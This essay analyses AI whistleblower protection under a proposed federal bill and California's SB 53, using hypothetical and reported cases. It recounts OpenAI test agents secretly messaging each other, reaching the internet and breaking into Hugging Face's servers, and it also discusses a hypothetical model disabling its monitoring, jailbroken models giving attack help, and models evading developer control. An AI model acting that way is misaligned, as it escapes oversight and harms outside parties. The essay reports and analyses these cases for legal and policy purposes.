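| AI agents are getting out of their test environment, as they did before the Hugging Face incident | Doubtful | Likely not, before a break-in | Doubtful in May 2026, likely covered by early July |
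| Tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but experts disagree | Likely not | Likely not | Doubtful |
| There is a 5% chance that people will lose control of AI within ten years | Likely not | Likely not | Likely not |
| A company has lawfully weakened its own promise to pause development | Likely not | Likely not | Likely not, until the change affects a dangerous model |

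### A model that can plan cyberattacks

In Bullock and Arnold's example of easily evaded safeguards, evaluators running a routine safety test find that a company's newest model can, after some jailbreaking, plan and carry out cyberattacks. They believe the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company releases the model with the weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then confidentially reports the results to a government agency.

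The security definition doesn't help her, because a user who jailbreaks the model gets an attack plan and not a copy of the model.

The federal-law clause might help if the company's public statements deceived customers or investors, but releasing the model may well be lawful. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company has broken any law. They think a prosecutor might bring charges successfully after a disaster, since some federal criminal laws are very broad, but the employee has to decide whether to report before any disaster happens.

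Bullock and Arnold compare this with Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, other services with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts allowed those services until the Supreme Court reversed the rulings in 2005. A worker who had to wait for the law to cover a new AI model could wait just as long.

Her best claim is under the danger clause. The model exists, the evaluators have tested it, and anyone who can get around the safeguards can use it now. If she also reports how weak the safeguards are, she describes an inadequate response as well as a danger. The employer's best argument is that nobody has yet carried out such an attack, so the damage is only the evaluators' opinion. Her claim would be stronger if she explained which services would fail and who depends on them, because a hospital losing power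 is plainly a matter of public safety, while a figure of tens of millions of dollars describes a financial loss.

Without the bill, her protection would depend on where she worked. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that most companies developing frontier models are headquartered in California, whose general whistleblower statute covers only reports of illegality. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. An evaluator in Chicago might therefore have a claim where her colleague in San Francisco would have none under California's general statute.

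### The warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents that were supposed to work offline, and mostly alone, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while trying to pass their tests, though no person had told them to.

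The independent research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of how the agents collaborated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The evidence about earlier warning signs therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which says it checked its understanding with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike.

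That account shows how the same warning could gain protection over a few weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. An employee who reported this immediately would have had a doubtful claim to protection under the danger clause. The agents had broken the company's rules, but she would have had little evidence that they would attack anyone outside the company, and managers had not had a chance to respond.

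Her claim would have been stronger after 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that day, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. She could have reported that decision as a failure to respond.

By early July she would probably have qualified. The agents' activity had caused an outage, and the security team had repaired the affected system before restarting the evaluations. OpenAI says the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An employee who did know could have reported that the company was about to repeat the same kind of test without dealing with the agents' behavior. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and within days they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

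She would still have needed to show a danger to the public. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. That is serious for one company, but an employer could argue that it does not threaten public safety. She would answer that many other organizations use the software and models that Hugging Face hosts, and that agents able to break into one company without instructions could break into another. The employer might reply that the agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it could help with their test, and that a hospital's computers could not have helped. She has the better argument, because the agents were choosing their own targets.

 

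A court should also ignore the later attack when it decides whether her belief was reasonable at the time. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A worker would cite this as an admission, and the company would reply that it was speaking with hindsight. Sayidali and colleagues use the incident to argue for the bill, but they assume the employee already believed there was a substantial and specific danger. The harder question in May would have been whether her evidence supported that belief.

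The security definition is less certain to apply. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and a model's bad behavior does not by itself let anyone acquire the model. But the agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, Axios reports. An employee who had warned that the same weaknesses let intruders reach a leading model's weights would have had a good claim, but one who knew only about the message board would not.

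The federal-law clause would probably not have covered a warning given before any break-in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to change the underlying law. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that his proposal would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. If it passed, the clause could cover an employee who reported missing safeguards before an agent attacked anyone, unless the offense also required a completed break-in.

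### A disputed biological-weapon test

LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. If the tests were that clear, the danger clause would probably cover an employee who reported the results and the decision to release.

Test results can be harder to interpret. A model might answer written questions about a virus better than most biologists, while experts disagree about whether an amateur could use the answers in a laboratory. The employee would need to show only that a reasonable person with her training and information could agree with her, not that most experts did. A split among experts might help her, since it suggests that reasonable people hold her view.

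What the experts disagree about matters more than how many are on each side. If they all think the model gives dangerous help, but some expect one attacker in ten to succeed and others one in a thousand, the employee can still describe a real danger of uncertain likelihood. But if half of them think the model adds nothing to what a textbook provides, the company can argue that releasing the model creates no danger.

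The company could also say that it consulted outside experts and followed their advice, which sounds like an appropriate response. The employee would have a good answer if managers had consulted only people likely to agree with them. Her best evidence would be that, before the release, managers refused to run a further test that could have settled the dispute.

The other two routes to coverage are weak. Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help an organization do so, but a company that offers a model to the public would not ordinarily know that a particular user was building one. The security definition would cover the report only if the model were also poorly protected against theft. An employee who knew of such a weakness should mention it, because that part of her report would not depend on the biologists' dispute.

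### A 5 percent chance within ten years

A researcher might believe there is a 5 percent chance that, within ten years, AI systems will act against their developers' wishes and nobody will be able to stop them. If she cannot name a model that would do this or a fault that would cause it, she is reporting neither a security lapse nor a breach of law, and her warning would probably fail under the danger clause too.

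The main problem is that the researcher's figure is a personal estimate. Another well-informed researcher might say 0.1 percent or 50 percent, and a judge would have no obvious way to check any of these figures. By contrast, an engineer who calculated a 5 percent chance that a dam would collapse within ten years could point to a crack in the dam and show her calculation. The researcher would also struggle to say what her employer should already have done, since she has not identified anything for it to fix.

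Her forecast also shows that likelihood, timing and severity can support different conclusions about a risk. The expected number of deaths from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause.

| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and soon | 30% this year | 10 | 3 |
| Unlikely and distant | 0.1% over ten years | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

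The distant danger has an expected death toll more than 300 times as large. Even averaged over the decade, it comes to about 100 expected deaths a year, compared with 3 for the likely danger. Yet a court might protect a warning about the likely danger and reject one about the distant danger as remote, because a larger death toll does not make a danger more "specific".

In the negligence case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. Courts do not use this kind of formula for whistleblowers.

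The researcher could strengthen her report by describing what she can observe now. For example, a named model might have switched off its monitoring software in 4 of 200 test runs, and managers might plan to let it run the company's servers next month without fixing the problem. Running the servers would give the model a route to causing harm, but she would still need to show how that harm could reach people outside the company.

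But that report concerns one fault in one model, while her main fear may be that the whole industry is moving too fast. The bill would give her little protection for saying so.

### A weaker promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

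An employee who thought the change was reckless would have had little to report under the bill. No general federal law required Anthropic to keep the pledge, and changing it did not help anyone steal a model. Because the company published its new policy, it would also be hard to argue that the change deceived anyone.

The danger clause would probably not help either. A promise to pause is about how a company will respond to a future danger, so weakening it is not yet a failure to respond to a specific one. The company could also argue that pausing would not make the public safer if its competitors continued. The worker would have to identify a danger that weakening the promise creates or leaves in place.

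She could do so once the new policy affected a particular model. If a test revealed a serious danger that would have triggered a pause under the old policy, and managers continued without an effective safeguard, she could report the test and their decision. The abandoned pledge would help show what the company had once considered an appropriate response. The company could answer that circumstances had changed, but it would have to explain why the new response was adequate for that model.

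### How speculative is too speculative?

Bullock and Arnold write that, "for better or worse", the bill will probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Sayidali and colleagues stress that a worker does not have to show a broken law or a catastrophe. These claims are compatible because the first is about how likely and how close a harm must be, while the second is about how bad it must be and whether it must be illegal.

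A harm can therefore qualify without being catastrophic. OnLabor says an employee who discloses that some models can induce emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes is "certainly" describing a substantial and specific danger to public health. That is too confident, because the employee would still need evidence connecting a model to the episodes and would have to report an inadequate response to the danger. But she could point to people who had already become ill, unlike the researcher with a ten-year forecast.

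The bill may therefore cover reports of a moderate harm already under way better than reports of a catastrophe that has not begun. The National Whistleblower Center obscures this difference by saying the bill protects workers who reasonably believe they have identified a "significant risk". The researcher could reasonably consider loss of control a significant risk and still not be covered by the danger clause.

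Neither Bullock and Arnold's phrase nor the case law gives a clear boundary for cases such as the biological-weapon test. The boundary may also move quickly. A worker's prediction in 2024 that AI agents would someday escape a test and attack another company might have seemed speculative, but by August 2026 OpenAI was calling such an event a "warning shot". One accurate prediction does not validate others, but it is a reason for judges to be careful about calling a danger remote just because nothing like it has happened.

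### Should the law filter out early warnings?

The main argument for a strict danger test is that it protects trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain their competitors' weights and methods by hiring away employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

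These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to limit what it may cover. The bill's list of recipients already excludes competitors and the public. Leaks would still be possible, since a worker could send technical details to any member of Congress, and not every office is equipped to keep them safe. S. 1792 does not create a government hotline or office for AI disclosures, which another LawAI commentary recommends partly to assure companies that officials will handle sensitive information securely.

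A strict test might also save regulators time, because large numbers of vague forecasts could make urgent reports harder to find. However, the bill does not require an agency to investigate every report it receives. An official could read a forecast and set it aside, and the bill would still bar the employer from firing the worker for sending it.

Insiders who warn about lawful conduct could also face liability under trade-secret law. As LawAI explains, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger without suspecting illegality may not qualify. Her employer could argue that handing over a secret test report was not a "lawful act", and the whistleblower bill protects only lawful acts. The bill prevents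 contracts from waiving its protections, but trade-secret liability can arise without a contract.

A court might reject this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the danger clause's purpose. Until a court does, an engineer would be safer describing the danger without attaching secret technical material, even though the test results would strengthen her report. Congress could solve the problem by extending the immunity to confidential reports of any danger the bill covers.

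The argument against a strict test is that workers who are unsure whether they are protected may stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The office found that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. That finding is about contracts, not statutory definitions, but an employee who can't tell whether a danger is "specific" faces a similar problem. She may also risk losing valuable company shares, and Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether the bill would protect those shares.

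The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* lists a duty on companies to inform employees of their whistleblower rights. The bill has no such duty. Adding one would help workers who don't know the law exists, but an evaluator could not learn from a notice whether her particular test result was alarming enough to qualify.

An employee who spoke up about OpenAI's agents in late May would have given the company about six weeks to act before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but her claim would have been weaker than if she had waited until July. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends requiring staff to report a capability well before it becomes an unacceptable risk, because dangerous abilities can appear with little warning. The recommendation is for a possible government project to build AI that matches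 or exceeds people in every cognitive area.

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests broadening the danger test for federal contractors to include a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. A similar test in the AI bill would help with disputed biological evaluations, since telling the government could lead to better tests or stronger safeguards. It might also protect the researcher with a ten-year forecast. But almost any disclosure about a powerful model might slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe, so Congress would need to require more than a trivial reduction.

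A better compromise would apply different tests to different recipients. A worker could tell her supervisor or a secure government office about any serious AI risk she reasonably believed existed, even if it was distant or experts disagreed about it. The stricter danger test would still apply to reports sent elsewhere in government. A company would lose little secrecy when an employee spoke to her own manager. Under these tests, the employee who noticed the agents' behavior in May could have raised it without first deciding whether it was a "substantial and specific danger".

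## How does California's SB 53 standard differ?

California's SB 53 already protects some AI workers who warn of dangers that break no law. Any employee may report a breach of law, including SB 53 itself, but only an employee whose job involves the risk of serious AI incidents may report a lawful danger. That danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The federal bill has no such thresholds and would protect many more workers. But SB 53 gives AI developers duties that federal law does not, and an employee who reports a danger under it does not have to show that her company responded badly.

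### Who may report what

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code predates SB 53 and applies to every industry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law. They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. SB 53 did not change this section, but it created new rules for AI developers, and employees can now report violations of those rules too.

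SB 53 also added section 1107.1, which applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop her from disclosing it, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws.

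A covered employee may report such a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), although companies must send their own incident reports there. LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, whom the federal bill names expressly.

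Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. The rest of the act suggests California's, because it lets the Attorney General forward employees' reports to the federal government. This makes little practical difference, since the U.S. Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

### What makes a risk catastrophic

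SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and involves a very large harm. The risk must be that something a frontier developer does with a foundation model, whether building, storing, using or releasing it, will play a material part in that harm. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The harm must leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or cause property losses above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

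- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

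Luskin objects to the exclusion for lawful federal activity, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. If an evaluator thought a lawful military use of her company's model endangered civilians, SB 53's danger provision would not protect her for reporting it. The federal bill has no similar exclusion.

Even if the risk is catastrophic, the employee must also describe a "specific and substantial danger". A court would probably read this phrase much like "substantial and specific danger" in the federal employees' law. A researcher who predicts a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI within ten years fears far more than 50 deaths, but she would probably fail this test, as she would the federal one, because she can't point to a specific danger.

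The public health or safety requirement also makes the $1 billion property threshold less useful to employees. An AI system that could steal $2 billion from banks without human supervision would create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, but an employee reporting it would still have to explain how the theft endangered public health or safety. The threshold may therefore help her only when an attack also threatens people, for example by cutting power to a hospital.

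### Why the act defines a critical safety incident twice

For employees, the Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or removal of, model weights that results in death, bodily injury or a loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

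A second version, in the Business and Professions Code, determines which incidents a company must report. It covers only frontier models and excludes weight thefts that cause only property loss. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

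The Labor Code version instead determines who counts as a covered employee. An employee whose job involves the risk of an incident is covered, and she may report a danger before any incident happens. Luskin argues that concerns should not have to result in "these dramatic occurrences" before an employee may report them, but the definition doesn't require that.

The difference between the two versions could still matter greatly to security staff. LawAI suggests that anyone who works on information security might be a covered employee, because they address the risk that an intruder will access the model weights and cause a loss of property. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks.

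An employee may be able to find out which reading of "covered employee" her company uses. SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights. A company can do this by posting a notice at work, which would not reveal who is covered, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and making sure she acknowledges it. An engineer who had acknowledged a written notice would have good evidence that the company regarded her as covered.

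SB 53 does not protect every warning about the risks a covered employee is responsible for managing. Her job may include stopping a model from escaping and injuring one person, but her warning that this could happen would not describe a catastrophic risk unless the possible harm was much greater. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for failing to protect people who warn of critical safety incidents, even when they use internal channels.

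### From "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk"

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the version of 27 March 2025, which protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a "critical risk", defined as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm could come from any cyberattack, with or without a human in charge, and could result from more than one incident.

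By July the bill's term was "catastrophic risk". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the harm could now arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the model might conduct a cyberattack or assist in one. That version also protected contractors and would have stopped developers from silencing outside firms that assessed catastrophic risks for them.

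The amendments of 5 September cut the number of deaths or injuries required to 50 but narrowed much of the rest. A harm now had to come from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), says that the bill's supporters in the legislature narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". It lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that the same round of changes replaced "an employee" with "a covered employee".

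Several trade groups still opposed the bill or wanted further amendments, while Anthropic supported it. It became law on 29 September. The final act is less generous to whistleblowers than the drafts in most respects other than its death threshold, which is more generous.

### The two standards side by side

The table compares the standards for reporting a danger, except where it mentions violations of law.

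| | Federal bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone have broken the law? | Not under the danger clause | No for a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk; yes for everyone else |
| Size of harm | "Substantial", with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident |
| Kind of harm | Any danger that AI may pose to the public | Weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes, or evading control |
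| National security | Included | Not included unless public health or safety is also in danger |
| Model theft | A weakness that could allow it is enough | A weakness must create a catastrophic risk or break one of the act's rules |
| Employer's response | Someone must have failed to respond appropriately | No such condition |
| Who may report | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Covered employees; any employee may report a violation |
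| Which developers | Any employer in commerce, whether or not it develops AI | Frontier developers; other California employers only for violations of law |
| Legal force | A proposal | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The following examples of reports make the differences easier to see. In each, the employee works for a large frontier developer in California and has good evidence for what she says.

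### Forty deaths, or 200 in separate incidents

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives expert help with releasing a toxic gas in a crowded building, and she fears an attack would kill 40 people. If that is the worst outcome she can foresee, SB 53 does not protect her report of the danger. LawAI makes the same point about a risk of 49 deaths and notes that New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

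The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would be enough. The definition also requires only a risk of reaching that threshold. If the evaluator thought 40 deaths most likely but saw a one-in-five chance of 60, she could argue that the higher toll was a "foreseeable and material" risk.

Under the federal bill, she would not need to do this arithmetic. Forty deaths are clearly a substantial harm, since courts have accepted traffic accidents on one road as substantial. She would still have to show that an attack was reasonably likely and fairly close, and that someone had failed to respond appropriately.

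Suppose a chatbot gives people dangerous advice about combining medicines, and 200 of them die over a year in separate households. SB 53's danger provision would not cover a report about this, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. The definition describes an incident as something the model does, such as helping to make a weapon, so it would be hard to argue that the company's decision to release the chatbot was the single incident. Even if that argument succeeded, the provision would not cover the report, because bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

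The words the legislature deleted in September could have mattered in a case that fit them better. If a model attacked one hospital after another for several months and a few patients died each time, an employee could have called the attacks a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final text, she would have to show that one attack could cause enough harm by itself.

The federal bill would probably cover both the chatbot and the hospital attacks if the company knew about the deaths and did too little in response. Deaths that have already happened are some of the best evidence that a danger is specific.

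### A $5 billion cyberattack under human direction

LawAI concludes that SB 53 does not cover an attack that a human directs, however large it is. For example, an employee might discover that criminals could use her company's model to disable power stations and cause $5 billion in damage. The attack would endanger the public and easily exceed SB 53's property threshold, but on LawAI's reading the law would not cover it because the criminals would be directing the model.

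That is probably right if a person chooses the targets and approves each step. It is less certain if a criminal types one instruction and leaves the model to work for several days. The act refers to "oversight, intervention, or supervision", and someone can order an attack without supervising it. An employee could argue that the first instruction was not "meaningful" oversight of everything that followed. An employee would not have needed this argument under the July draft, which covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

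The federal danger clause covers dangers from the development, deployment or use of AI, so it applies whether a human or the model is in charge. It also covers national security, which would help the employee if the criminals worked for a foreign government. Her main difficulty would be showing that the company had responded inadequately, for example by keeping a safeguard it knew was easy to evade.

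### Exposed weights

Under the federal bill, a worker who finds the weights of her company's newest model on a poorly protected server can report this as an AI security vulnerability without predicting what a thief would do with the weights.

SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The July draft treated any unauthorized access to the weights as a critical safety incident, but it would not have covered a server that no intruder had reached. The final version counts such access only if it results in death or injury or, for the purpose of identifying covered employees, loss of property.

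A covered employee might still be able to describe the exposed server as a catastrophic risk, since the definition includes a developer's "storage" of a model. She would have to argue that someone could steal the weights, remove the safeguards and use the model to make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. Each step is possible, but a company could say that the whole sequence was too speculative to be a specific danger.

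She may do better with the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. If the company's framework limits access to the weights to a short list of staff, but the server is open to everyone in the company, any employee may report the breach as a violation of law. If the company promises only "appropriate" security, a breach will be much harder to identify. The federal bill would protect her whatever the company had promised.

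### A false claim about a safety framework

SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its published framework, such as announcing that it ran every test in the framework when it skipped two. A separate rule forbids all frontier developers to make such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. An engineer does not have to be a covered employee to report either kind of statement. LawAI says that employees can now correct such statements for the first time, at least to government authorities.

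The federal bill would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company had also broken a federal law, such as the rules against deceiving customers or investors, or that it had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. SB 53 makes the false statement itself a violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake about the two tests might not be a violation.

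Skipping the tests would be a violation too, even if the company said nothing about them, but people may disagree about what a framework requires. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a blog post, claims that OpenAI did not follow its own framework for a coding model that had reached a high-risk threshold, and reports that OpenAI reads the framework differently. The blog is a weak source for the accusation, but it describes a dispute that SB 53 makes possible. An employee who reported the same conduct would need reasonable cause to believe that it broke the framework, but not proof.

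SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who thought it was reckless to drop a promise to pause development could report the company for failing to publish a justification, but not for publishing a bad one, unless it was misleading.

### A danger the company is handling well

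Suppose a covered employee finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a nerve agent. Her managers postpone the release and start building a strong safeguard. If she reports the danger to the government, the federal danger clause would probably not protect her, because her managers have not failed to respond appropriately.

Her claim under SB 53 depends only on what she has reasonable cause to believe about the danger, so her managers' good work does not disqualify her report. That work could still weaken her claim indirectly, because the company's activities must "pose" a danger, and a model that nobody outside the company can use poses less of one. Her claim would be stronger if hundreds of staff were already using the model or if the company had set a new release date.

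SB 53 does not require that the company failed to respond to the danger, and this difference matters more for a first warning. An evaluator who tells her manager about an alarming test result before anyone has had time to respond has a doubtful claim under the federal bill. SB 53 would protect that warning if she was a covered employee and the danger was catastrophic.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update anyone who uses it every month on the investigation and the actions taken. Each quarter, developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the federal bill became law, the monthly updates could help a worker decide whether the company's response was appropriate, and could later serve as evidence of what she knew.

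A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished her.

### Which companies does SB 53 cover?

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

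As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is now a poor guide because developers have trained new models since then, and because it could include only companies whose use of computing power was publicly known. The revenue test also combines companies under common control, which could make xAI a large developer because Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, whose revenue is far above the $500 million threshold.

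A newer official count would be hard to produce from the documents SB 53 requires. A company's transparency report must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to state how much computing power was used to train the model. An employee at a company that has not acknowledged being a frontier developer may therefore have to work out whether section 1107.1 applies to her. She could still report ordinary violations of law under section 1102.5.

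SB 53's coverage may change, because the act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which companies qualify. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), still listed which companies the rules should cover among the choices California had to make.

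### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

The best-known test of SB 53's thresholds so far concerned a company's duty to report, not a whistleblower. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California legislative committee held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

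LawAI reached nearly the same conclusion. It found that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, was possible but much less clear. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, but the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for deliberate tests might not apply. It would be harder to show that their deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

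An employee who had warned of the attack in early July would have faced a similar problem. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and both behaviors fit the definition of a catastrophic risk. But she would also have needed reason to think that an attack could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An attack on one company's servers was not close to that, though she could have argued that the next target might be a hospital. By then the federal bill, which has no numerical threshold, would probably have protected her.

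California law would also have let her report OpenAI if she reasonably believed it had broken its own safety framework, however small the likely harm.

Pho reports that Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, wants California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's request that the state amend the framework "to expand safeguards". More safeguards would not necessarily give employees more to report, but any new duty on developers would, automatically, through section 1102.5.

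It is much harder to tell whether employees have used SB 53, because the act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A report could reach the Attorney General without becoming public. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the reports the office has reviewed. That could give the first official indication of whether employees are using the danger provision or mostly reporting broken rules.

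### The case against SB 53's threshold

Luskin calls the catastrophic-risk standard arbitrary, ambiguous and difficult to prove. She expects companies to dispute each of its qualifications, making cases long and expensive. LawAI views the act as a whole more favorably but shares this concern. It calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and expects it to discourage potential whistleblowers, because nobody can calculate exactly how much harm a new kind of risk would cause.

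Luskin's complaint that employees need more than a good-faith belief is weaker. She says this requirement departs from standard whistleblower law, but many whistleblower laws require a reasonable belief, as does the federal bill she prefers. LawAI describes "reasonable cause to believe" as a standard that generally favors whistleblowers.

Both also object that SB 53 excludes contractors. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses, so the person who finds a dangerous ability may have no protection. LawAI thinks a contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. The federal bill would cover her whether or not she counted as one.

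The penalties for retaliation are small as well. LawAI says that the state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower, one hundredth of the $1 million maximum for a large developer that breaks its own framework. A lawsuit could cost the company more, since LawAI says that an employee who wins could recover damages. But Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify compensation or back pay, so an employee would probably have to rely on other California remedies, which the act leaves available.

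### The case for a narrow standard

According to LawAI, one advantage of limiting who may report a danger that breaks no law is that employees who manage serious risks are likely to understand them best. A regulator with few AI specialists might learn more from ten reports by a safety team than from a hundred by staff who had seen one strange answer from a chatbot.

That argument supports restrictions on reports to the government better than restrictions on reports inside the company, but SB 53 restricts both. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that agents are exchanging unauthorized messages. The company would want her to tell her supervisor, who could ask a specialist to check. But if her job doesn't make her a covered employee and she has no reason to suspect a violation, SB 53 doesn't protect her when she tells her supervisor.

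A second argument for narrow definitions is that they give companies and workers clearer limits. The threshold of "more than 50" people is more precise than "substantial", but it is hard to apply because an employee can seldom know whether an attack would harm 45 people or 55. The list of three kinds of conduct is more useful in practice, because an evaluator can usually tell whether her concern involves a weapon or a model that evades control.

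SB 53's limits are clearest where it gives companies specific duties. An engineer can compare a published framework with what her managers did and identify a skipped test. She doesn't have to estimate how many people might die, and her job title doesn't matter.
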